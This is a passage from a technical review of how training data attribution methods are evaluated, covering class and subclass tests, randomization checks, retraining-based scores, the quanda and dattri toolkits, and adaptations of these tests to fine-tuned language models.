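The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls sensitivity to the model's parameters necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Binder, Weber and colleagues, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against using the randomization test to rank methods at all. They studied heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that matter to a prediction, and showed that pure noise gets some of the best scores. Noise would also pass the randomization test when the explanations are training examples, since two random rankings are unrelated. It would fail the class tests, because it would score at the random baseline.

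Binder and colleagues also found that after they randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, its outputs were still clearly correlated with the original ones, partly because the network has connections that skip layers. A faithful explanation should then stay similar too. Two types of heatmap that did poorly on the randomization test did better than several gradient methods when they blurred the regions marked as important and measured the effect on the prediction.

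This criticism applies only partly here, because Hanawa and colleagues compared the trained model with a fully random one. But even a random network tends to give similar activations to similar images, and on MNIST, where images of the same digit overlap, a trained network may rely on much the same similarities. All-layer cosine's failure on MNIST therefore shows that its ranking depends little on training, but not that the ranking misdescribes the network.

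In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) computed several gradient-based scores on untrained, randomly initialised models, including a ResNet-9 for photographs of cats and dogs. Most of the methods still predicted the effects of retraining, and found mislabelled examples, better than chance. A gradient depends on the input and label even before training, so it already contains some information about an example's effect. A good estimate of that effect may therefore partly survive randomisation.

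### A correct match can hide the reason

A same-class example may share more than one feature with the test example, and the tests do not check which one mattered. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) studied ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. They compressed the training photographs of half the bird species in a dataset, leaving marks that people can barely see. The trained networks matched compressed test photographs to sensible-looking parts of birds, but similarity scores and accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers used the uncompressed versions. The networks had used the compression marks, and a user shown two matching bird heads could not tell this from the match.

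In their *DualView* experiments, Yolcu and colleagues tested for this kind of hidden reason by planting one. They added a fixed mark to some training images of one class, put the same mark on test images of other classes, and kept the test images that the network assigned to the marked class. A method succeeded if its top-scored training example carried the mark. About 30% of the class was marked, so a method that picked at random within the predicted class would always pass the identical-class test but find a marked image only about 30% of the time.

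| Method | MNIST, subclass | MNIST, planted mark | CIFAR-10, subclass | CIFAR-10, planted mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.975 | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.500 |
| Representer points | 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.358 | 0.597 |
| DualView | 0.663 | 0.758 | 0.486 | 0.430 |
| Influence function | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.480 | 0.000 |

The gradient similarity here compares gradients of the network's outputs, and the CIFAR-10 version compresses them by random projection. The representer point method multiplies the dot product of two last-layer representations by a weight for each training example. It scored poorly on the subclass test on both datasets but found the planted mark most often. The CIFAR-10 comparison is rough because only 72 test images met the conditions.

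The influence function never found the mark, possibly because marked images were easy for the network to classify and so had very short gradients.

### Similarity and effect can rank methods in opposite orders

The ranking of the two classes of method reverses when the task is to find mislabelled training data. Yolcu and colleagues changed some training labels at random, trained a network, and added up the absolute relevance of each training example over the test set. They then ranked the examples from highest total to lowest and recorded how quickly the mislabelled ones appeared. The score is 1 if all the mislabelled examples come first and 0 if they all come last, and random order gives 0.5.

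On MNIST, gradient similarity scored 0.975 on the subclass test and 0.030 on mislabelled data, while the influence function scored 0.096 and 0.991. The differences were smaller on CIFAR-10, where gradient similarity scored 0.841 and 0.276 and the influence function scored 0.480 and 0.907.

A score of 0.030 is far from random, since reversing the list would give a score of 0.970. The score is probably low because a picture of a 7 labelled "3" has little in common with either group, so its total relevance is small. Its pixels differ from those of the 3s, and its gradient belongs to a different output from that of the 7s. The influence function gives the same picture a high total because the network fits it badly and its gradient is large. This is also why the influence function tends to return outliers in the class tests.

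This task does not show which method is more accurate about single predictions, because it sums absolute scores over many predictions and involves no retraining. In a test that did involve retraining, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, ranked the training examples by estimated harm to performance on a clean set of images, removed the top 10% and retrained. Accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points with the best version of TracIn and by 2.2 points with the best version of the influence function. Accuracy fell when they chose the examples by similarity of representations or at random.

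Gradient comparisons did well in some versions of that experiment. When a fifth of the labels were wrong, 84% of the examples that a loss-gradient comparison ranked in the most harmful 1% were mislabelled. Unlike the score in *DualView*, this score used the loss and kept its sign. So the reversal on MNIST depends on how the gradients are compared.

#### Why an atypical dog can support the label "cat"

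According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the training examples with the largest impact on a prediction should look like the test image. This is often a reasonable expectation, but an example's effect also depends on how much the model still has to learn from it. Li and colleagues write the first-order effect as a product of three parts: how the prediction responds to the model's outputs, how the training and test inputs interact through the parameters, and how strongly the training example pushes on the outputs. The third part is very small for an example the model already fits well.

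Suppose a softmax regression sorts animals into cats, dogs and foxes, and gives a reddish test cat the probabilities (0.50, 0.05, 0.45). With the label "cat", its residual is (−0.50, 0.05, 0.45). A typical training cat has probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the residual (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01). A training dog that looks like a fox has probabilities (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) and the residual (0.05, −0.95, 0.90).

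If all inputs have length 1, and the test cat has a cosine of 0.9 with the training cat and 0.3 with the dog, the gradient dot products are

$$0.015 \times 0.9 \approx 0.014 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.333 \times 0.3 \approx 0.100.$$

A small training step on the dog lowers the loss on the test cat about seven times as much as the same step on the training cat does. From the dog, the model learns that a reddish animal with pointed ears need not be a fox, which is the correction required to predict "cat". The gradient dot product therefore returns the dog and fails the identical-class test, although it correctly identifies the example with the larger effect. Gradient cosine scores the training cat 0.82 and the dog 0.11, so it returns the training cat and passes.

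Removing an unusual dog can also affect a prediction more than removing one of hundreds of ordinary cats, because the remaining cats make up for the loss, while nothing else may replace the dog. An example from another class can also work against a prediction. Training on a dog that looks like a cat lowers the probability of "cat", so removing that dog would raise it.

In the 2021 experiments, the influence function returned the same few outliers for many different predictions. Those outliers may really have had large effects, or the approximation may have been poor, and retraining is needed to tell which.

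### Retraining as a check

The most direct check is to retrain without one training example, known as leave-one-out retraining. Because results vary between training runs, the usual target is now an average over runs:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(z;\, \theta(\mathcal{D}\setminus z_i,\, \xi)) - \ell(z;\, \theta(\mathcal{D},\, \xi))\big].$$

Here $\xi$ stands for the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) compares this average to the effect of a treatment in a controlled trial.

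The effect of one example is usually tiny compared with the variation between runs. If the loss on a test example varies by 0.05 from run to run and removing a training example changes it by 0.001, it takes about 20,000 independent pairs of runs to bring the standard error down to half the effect. Giving both runs in a pair the same starting weights and data order can greatly reduce this number. *LoRIF* (2026) did so for GPT2-small, a small language model, and still trained 2,550 models to measure 50 removals. Each of its 50 repeats trained one model on the full data, which contained only 1,024 text sequences, and 50 models with one example missing.

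#### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once gives a larger and more stable signal. The linear datamodeling score draws $M$ random subsets of the training data, usually half of it, and trains new models on each. For each subset $S_j$, it predicts the model's output on a test example $z$ by adding up the relevance scores of the examples in the subset. The score is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs $f_{S_j}(z)$, averaged over test examples:

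$$\mathrm{LDS}(z) = \operatorname{Spearman}_{j=1,\dots,M}\Big(f_{S_j}(z),\; \sum_{z' \in S_j} R(z, z')\Big).$$

This measures something different from the class tests, because every training example contributes. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* warns that one outlier can spoil the result. If 50,000 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum over a random half varies by about 11. Adding one score of 100 would dominate the predictions, even if all the others were accurate. A method could also rank the first few examples badly and still do well overall, or the reverse.

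The computation is heavy here as well. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, used 300 subsets of CIFAR-10 and trained 40 networks on each, for a total of 12,000. They showed that random variation in training lowers the measured correlation in a predictable way. If $\lambda$ is the variance between runs divided by the variance between subsets, and $R$ is the number of runs per subset, then

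$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}.$$

The median $\lambda$ was 3.43 for CIFAR-10. At that value, a perfect method would get a correlation of only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. (The formula is for Pearson correlation, which was close to Spearman correlation in the experiments.) The noise was much smaller for two fine-tuned language models, with $\lambda$ values of 0.19 and 0.39.

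Vary and colleagues estimate the variance between runs and subtract it, which needs only two runs per subset. With this correction, they matched the accuracy of the usual five-run score using a fifth to a half of the training. They also corrected a bias caused by using too few subsets, and then reached with 32 subsets the accuracy that had previously required 96.

#### Which removal effect

The quanda guide *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?* describes retraining measures as ground truth for methods that estimate removal effects. Recent work has distinguished several such effects, and even perfect retraining captures only one of them.

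Influence functions, for instance, may accurately estimate something other than the effect of full retraining. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarises earlier findings that practical calculations can instead track how a model would respond if it stayed close to its current state. In that case, a mismatch with leave-one-out retraining means the two methods measure different quantities, and the influence estimate isn't necessarily wrong.

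Averages can also hide an effect. Suppose every run trained with a certain example gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, while without it half the runs give 0.2 and half give 0.8. The mean stays at 0.5, so average leave-one-out retraining shows no effect, even though removing the example changes the probability by 0.3 in every run. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose predicting how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data.

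The linear datamodeling score has a similar limitation. Zhang and colleagues point out that it can evaluate attribution for a training procedure but not for one specific trained model. The class tests, like many of the methods they compare, concern a specific model's predictions.

A closer match for one model is to repeat its training run with an example left out of a single update. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effect of leaving the example out, and found that accuracy depends strongly on training settings. For a convolutional network on MNIST, their improved method had a rank correlation with the real effects of 0.79 at a low learning rate and 0.09 at a rate a hundred times higher. The correlation for an older method that assumed the wrong optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) fell from 0.53 to 0.02.

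A tester can avoid much of this difficulty with logistic regression, where the starting weights and data order hardly matter after full training. The Vehicle training set has 423 examples and its logistic regression has 76 parameters, so measuring the effect of every removal takes 424 short training runs. The tester can then run the identical-class test on these measured effects. If the most helpful training example has the predicted class only 80% of the time, a method that estimates removal effects accurately should score 0.80, and a method that scores 1.00 must be measuring something other than removal effects.

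### The argument from user trust

Hanawa and colleagues defend the class tests by arguing that users stop trusting a model whose explanations look broken, and they do not claim that the tests measure removal effects. They also cite a 2003 report in which users had more confidence in predictions explained by similar cases than in those explained by contributing features.

The research on algorithm aversion supports this defence only indirectly, because the prediction may be correct even when the explanation looks odd. More confidence is also not always better, since users should become less confident when the model is wrong.

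Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked people to predict whether an image classifier would label particular images correctly. People who got information about an image's nearest neighbours in the classifier's feature space predicted better, and the improvement seemed to depend on how similar the neighbours were to the image. This supports showing people examples that the model treats as similar. But the neighbours also seemed to change how participants themselves classified the images, so a convincing neighbour may lead a user to make the same mistake as the model.

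*PCNN* (2023) found this kind of over-reliance in a study with 60 users. Showing only neighbours from the predicted class often led users to accept wrong labels, because those neighbours looked so much like the image. Showing one neighbour from each of several probable classes improved users' judgments by almost 10 percentage points.

That result counts most against the top-ten version of the identical-class test, which requires every example to come from the predicted class. It counts less against the basic test, which checks only the highest-ranked example. *PCNN* presents examples from other classes as alternatives, and a user may react differently to an image of a dog presented as the reason for predicting "cat".

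#### Is a frog a fair reason?

Another objection to the subclass test is that a frog may be a good reason for calling a cat an animal. Hanawa and colleagues answer that users do not all group animals the same way, so only another cat is sure to satisfy everyone.

This answers the objection as far as acceptance goes, but it doesn't address the possibility that the network relied on features that cats and frogs share. In that case, another cat would suggest a distinction that the network never used. The frog might even be more useful, because a user who sees it with a cat can guess what the two share. A second cat leaves open whether the network recognised animals in general or only cats.

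Neither user study tested this case. A direct experiment would show people a correct "animal" prediction for a cat, with either another cat or a frog as the reason, and ask them to predict the model's label for new pictures. It would need to include pictures the model gets wrong, to distinguish better predictions from greater trust.

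## How to run the tests with existing toolkits and on language models

quanda, the Python toolkit from Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, includes both tests under the names class detection and subclass detection. Its versions work on classifiers. A language model that writes text has no fixed set of classes, so researchers have adapted the class test for it, and the adapted versions have problems of their own.

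### Class and subclass detection in quanda

A benchmark in the toolkit combines a network, its trained weights, its training and test data, and a metric. A tester can download a finished benchmark or train a new one. The table lists the finished benchmarks for the two tests. QNLI is a set of question-sentence pairs, labelled by whether the sentence answers the question. BERT is a language model that people often fine-tune as a classifier. The baselines assume classes of equal size.

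| Dataset | Network | Classes | Random baseline for class detection | Subclass detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 10 | 0.10 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 10 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | ResNet-50 | 50 | 0.02 | Yes |
| QNLI | BERT | 2 | 0.50 | No |

QNLI could not support a subclass test as it stands, because merging its two classes would leave a single label.

quanda's *Benchmarks Tutorial* trains a subclass benchmark on MNIST. A configuration file fixes the architecture, the optimizer and the number of epochs, the three datasets (training, validation and evaluation) with their preprocessing, and the number of superclasses. It also sets the grouping, which can be random or follow a mapping that the tester writes out. A wrapper called `LabelGroupingDataset` replaces the original labels with superclasses, and `SubclassDetection.train` trains the network on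 them. The `evaluate` function then runs an attribution method and returns its success rate, a number from 0 to 1. The tester still has to work out the two baselines from the class sizes.

#### Which label the attribution method receives

quanda's *Quickstart* lets the tester explain either the true label or the predicted one. Its examples use the predicted label, which Bareeva and colleagues recommend in general. Their sample code for class detection passes the predicted label both to the attribution method and to the metric, as the identical-class test requires.

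In subclass detection, the attribution method is given the superclass, and the metric compares original classes. Bareeva and colleagues define the score as a share of test examples and do not mention excluding those whose superclass the network predicts wrongly. Anyone reproducing the 2021 version should check how Bareeva and colleagues' release handles wrong predictions.

#### No built-in check of separation

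Bareeva and colleagues write that the test assumes the network represents the subclasses distinctly, but the toolkit's paper describes no check of this, and the tutorial includes none between training and evaluation. A tester can add one there, since the toolkit saves the trained network and gives access to the training data. Nearest-neighbour agreement and a linear probe need only the network, the data and the original labels.

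#### Settings that can spoil a result

One example in the *Quickstart* sets `max_eval_n` to 16, which limits the evaluation to 16 test images. That is enough to check that the code runs, but a real comparison needs a much higher limit. At a success rate of 0.5, the standard error with 16 images is 0.125, so a 95% interval would run from about 0.25 to 0.75.

Stored results are another risk. Attribution scores take a long time to compute, so quanda can save and reuse them. It identifies saved scores by the benchmark's name, the attribution method and its settings, and the choice of test examples, but not by the grouping into superclasses. If a tester repeats the subclass test with a new random grouping under the same name, quanda could reuse scores from the previous network. Each grouping should have its own name and directory.

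The toolkit also includes a check for outliers, called top-K cardinality. It counts the different training examples that appear among the top $k$ across the test set and divides by the largest possible number. For $k = 1$, a method scores 0.01 if its top-ranked examples for 500 test images all come from the same five training images, each appearing at least once.

#### The published demonstration

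Bareeva and colleagues demonstrated subclass detection on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They merged the cat classes into one label and the dog classes into another, then fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for ten epochs, which reached 56% accuracy. They compared representer points, an influence function, TracIn and TRAK (which works with compressed gradients) against a random baseline. They report the results in a chart and give no scores in the text.

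The design has two weaknesses as a subclass test. First, the ResNet-18 had already trained on ImageNet, whose labels separate dog breeds, so the subclasses were not hidden from it. Second, most of the 200 classes were not merged, which raises the superclass-only baseline. If nine classes were merged into two, cat and dog, 193 labels would remain. The baseline over the whole test set would then be 193/200, or 0.97, because the label identifies the original class for almost every photograph. On the cats and dogs alone, it would be 2/9, or 0.22. A tester who merges only some of the classes should therefore score only the test examples from merged classes.

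TRAK normally averages over several trained networks but used only one here, and the influence function and TracIn used only the final layer. Bareeva and colleagues give both as reasons for weaker attributions.

### Toolkits without a class test

*dattri* (2024) presents a library that focuses on computing attribution scores with influence functions, TracIn, representer points and TRAK. It evaluates these methods by how well they find mislabelled examples, by their correlation with leave-one-out retraining, and by the linear datamodeling score. None of these evaluations tests whether the top-scored training example has the same class as the test example.

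A tester can compute scores with dattri and run the class tests with quanda, which includes wrappers for dattri's methods, among them gradient cosine and the gradient dot product. Without quanda, it takes a few lines of code to find the highest-scoring training example for each test example and compare the two labels.

Seldon's *Similarity explanations for ImageNet*, a worked example for the company's Alibi library, contains an informal class check. It uses gradient cosine on a ResNet-50 to rank 1,000 photographs, 100 from each of ten ImageNet classes, by similarity to each of five test photographs. It then averages the scores within each class, and the test photograph's own class has the highest average in all five cases. The top-ranked photograph could still come from another class, so this check is weaker than the identical-class test.

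The example also passes the true labels to the attribution method, although the network got 14% of the 50 test photographs wrong. If it used predicted labels instead, some wrong predictions would have no matching training example, because the network can predict any of 1,000 classes and the reference photographs cover only ten. The training examples in a class test should cover every class the model can predict.

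### From classes to kinds of task

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and its training texts have no class labels. Ready-made benchmarks for such models often use tests other than the identical-class and identical-subclass tests. Quanda's GPT-2 benchmarks measure whether a method finds training texts that state a given fact. *Bergson* (2026), which presents an attribution library for language models, validates its methods with the linear datamodeling score, using 400 retrained copies of GPT-2 and 50 test texts.

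In 2024, Kwon, Wu and colleagues introduced DataInf, a fast approximation of the influence function for fine-tuned models. It replaces the inverse of an average of matrices with the average of their inverses, each of which has a simple formula. To evaluate it, they fine-tuned a model on several kinds of task and used the kind of task in place of a class, checking whether the most influential training examples were of the same kind as the test prompt.

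*Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) reuses their set-up. One dataset consists of sentence transformations, in which the model has to change a sentence in a specified way, and others consist of arithmetic word problems. Each dataset has ten kinds of task, with 90 training examples and 10 test examples of each kind, so a method ranks 900 training examples for each of 100 test prompts. A training example picked at random is of the right kind 10% of the time.

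The model is Llama-2-13B-chat, which has 13 billion parameters. It is fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves these parameters unchanged and trains two small matrices alongside each selected weight matrix. For a weight matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, the two small matrices have 81,920 entries in total in this set-up, while the original has 26 million. Computing gradients for every example is practical when they are taken only for the small matrices.

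This resembles the identical-subclass test more than the identical-class test, because nobody gives the model a label for the kind of task. The answer the model writes corresponds to the predicted class. If the tester computes the test gradient from the reference answer instead, the scores explain an answer that the model may not have given.

#### Why a high AUC can hide a failed test

Studies that follow DataInf usually report two measures that use more of the ranking than its first place. For a test prompt $z$ with $P$ training examples of the same kind and $Q$ of other kinds, the AUC is the share of pairs that the method puts in the right order:

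$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{PQ}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{same}}\;\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{other}} \mathbf{1}\big[R(z, i) > R(z, j)\big].$$

Random order gives 0.5. Recall is the share of the top $P$ examples that are of the same kind. Random order gives a recall of $P/(P+Q)$, which is 0.10 in this set-up.

A method can score high on both measures and still fail the top-one test every time. Suppose ten outliers of other kinds always come first, followed by all 90 examples of the right kind. The AUC is then $800/810$, or 0.99, and recall is $80/90$, or 0.89, but the top-one success rate is 0. Outliers are the most common cause of failure on the image tests, so the top-one rate is worth reporting too.

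### Results on language models

*For-Value* (2025) proposes a score that needs only one forward pass per example and no gradients. On sentence transformations, it reached perfect or nearly perfect AUC and recall on both language models tested. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it beat HyperINF, the strongest other method, by 6.5% in recall on the transformations and by 6% on both sets of word problems.

The paper's results for DataInf on vision-language models show why recall needs a baseline. On one task with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DataInf had an average AUC of 0.989 and a recall of 0.836. On another, its AUC was 0.520, about what random order would give, but its recall was 0.760. Random order would give that recall if about three quarters of the training examples counted as relevant.

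The choice of layer matters in language models as it does in image networks. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) computed influence separately for each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B on the three DataInf datasets. Early layers did worse on both measures, for both models and across methods, and the last attention layers usually did worse too. The best layer varied with the model, dataset and method but was generally between 20 and 24, well past the middle of both networks. A tester who uses only the first or last layer to save time may therefore underrate a method.

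Some methods also alter the model before scoring training examples. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* fine-tunes the model for five more epochs on the validation examples and computes influence from the fine-tuned model. The test then checks whether the method finds training examples of the same kind as those validation examples, so a good score may partly reflect the extra training. The score also describes the fine-tuned model rather than the one the tester set out to explain.

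#### Similarity of hidden representations

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) compared influence functions with RepSim on Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b. RepSim ranks training examples by the similarity of their hidden representations. The researchers took the examples that each method ranked highest for the validation prompts, fine-tuned new models on them and measured performance.

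On datasets of emotions and grammar, models trained on RepSim's selections did better than models trained on selections made with influence functions. On MathQA, a set of math questions, every method's selection worked about as well as the full training set, so that dataset hardly distinguishes the methods. The experiment measures how useful the selected examples are for training a new model, not whether the original model relied on them.

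*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* presents AirRep, a method meant to combine the two approaches. AirRep also compares vectors by their dot product, but it first trains them for attribution. The training takes extra compute, and the paper evaluates AirRep only on fine-tuning data.

### Matching by wording

A tester can often recognize the kind of task from the words alone. In the word-problem dataset, each of the ten kinds has its own template, with different details filled in. Consider these three problems:

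- "Anna buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each. What does she pay?"
- "Omar buys 7 cups at 2 dollars each. What does he pay?"
- "Anna has 4 pens and loses 3. How many remain?"

The first two problems contain 17 different words and numbers and share 7 of them, an overlap of 0.41. The first and third share only 4 of 18, or 0.22, even though they have the same name, object and numbers. Counting shared words therefore picks the right kind of problem without any model. Word overlap is a baseline here, as raw pixels are on MNIST, and a tester should run it through the same test and report its success rate beside the others.

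Gradient scores can pick up wording too. In the output layer, the gradient of a text's loss is a sum over its tokens. The dot product for two texts is

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{t'} \langle r_t, r'_{t'} \rangle\, \langle h_t, h'_{t'} \rangle,$$

where $h_t$ is the last hidden representation at position $t$ and $r_t$ is the residual for the token that follows. Suppose the model gives the actual token a probability of 0.5 at both positions and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of others. If the actual tokens are the same, the residuals have a dot product of about 0.25. If they differ, it is close to 0. The score is therefore largely a count of shared tokens, weighted by how similar their contexts are.

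That may help explain why, in earlier research cited by *Under the Influence* (2026), influence scores on language models seem to depend heavily on a text's surface structure and are poor at finding the texts that contain a particular fact. The paper also criticises earlier studies for not verifying that highly ranked examples had the property relevant to the model's behaviour. Its own experiment starts from pretraining data with a known property and tests whether influence functions return that data for queries that depend on the property.

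Other comparisons now include text matching as one of the methods. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* sorts methods by whether they use gradients, the model's hidden representations, text embeddings or shared words. For gradient methods, it retrieves the most helpful examples, on the assumption that training on similar texts is more likely to lower the loss than training on unrelated ones. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods on DATE-LM, a benchmark for language models. They found that no method was best on every task, that simpler baselines were a viable alternative to attribution methods, and that the results depended on how each task was set up.

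#### Separating kind from wording

To make the test harder to pass by matching words, the tester writes every kind of problem in several settings, such as shops, farms and schools. For a multiplication problem set in a shop, the tester excludes all other multiplication problems set in shops. The method then ranks multiplication problems set on farms and in schools alongside subtraction problems set in shops. Word overlap favours the subtraction problems, but the method passes only if it returns a multiplication problem.

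As with hidden subclasses, a failure counts against the method only if the model keeps the kinds of problem apart.

### Long texts

A longer text can have a longer or shorter gradient, depending on whether the code sums or averages the loss over tokens. If every token contributes a gradient of length 1 and these gradients are at right angles to one another, summing over $T$ tokens gives a gradient of length $\sqrt{T}$, while averaging gives $1/\sqrt{T}$.

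| Text | Summed loss | Averaged loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 5 | 0.20 |
| 400 tokens | 20 | 0.05 |

With a summed loss, the long text's gradient has four times the norm, which gives it an advantage in any dot product, while an averaged loss gives the short text the same advantage. Two libraries that both offer a "gradient dot product" can therefore rank the same examples differently. Gradient cosine gives the same result with either loss, since dividing by the gradient's norm removes the factor $1/T$.

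This can also decide the outcome of a class test. If worked solutions are much longer than the other examples, a summed loss ranks them higher for every prompt. The method then does well on worked-solution prompts and badly on the rest. Reporting a separate success rate for each kind of prompt would show this.

### What the model knew before fine-tuning

A pretrained language model has usually seen arithmetic problems and grammar exercises before anyone fine-tunes it. It probably already represents the two differently, so a method can match examples by kind of task without detecting anything the model learned in fine-tuning. The method also ranks only the 900 fine-tuning examples, although much of what the model uses to answer may come from pretraining texts.

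RepSim's selections worked better than those of influence functions on emotions and grammar, so the hidden representations probably contained information about these groups that the influence functions missed. This is some indirect evidence that the representations separate the groups. A more direct check is to measure how often nearest neighbours in the training set belong to the same group, using the fine-tuned model's representations, the representations from before fine-tuning, and word overlap. If the rate is high for all three, the groups are too easy to tell apart for the test to show what a method gets from the fine-tuned model. If it is high only after fine-tuning, a low success rate is evidence against the attribution method.

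To match the identical-subclass test more closely, the tester can fine-tune the model to answer every prompt with one of two letters. The tester randomly assigns the letter A to five of ten topics and B to the rest. The answer then reveals only the superclass, and if the loss is computed only on the answer, each example contributes a single token. The topics still differ in wording, so word overlap is still a necessary control. The model may also have already learned to tell the topics apart during pretraining.
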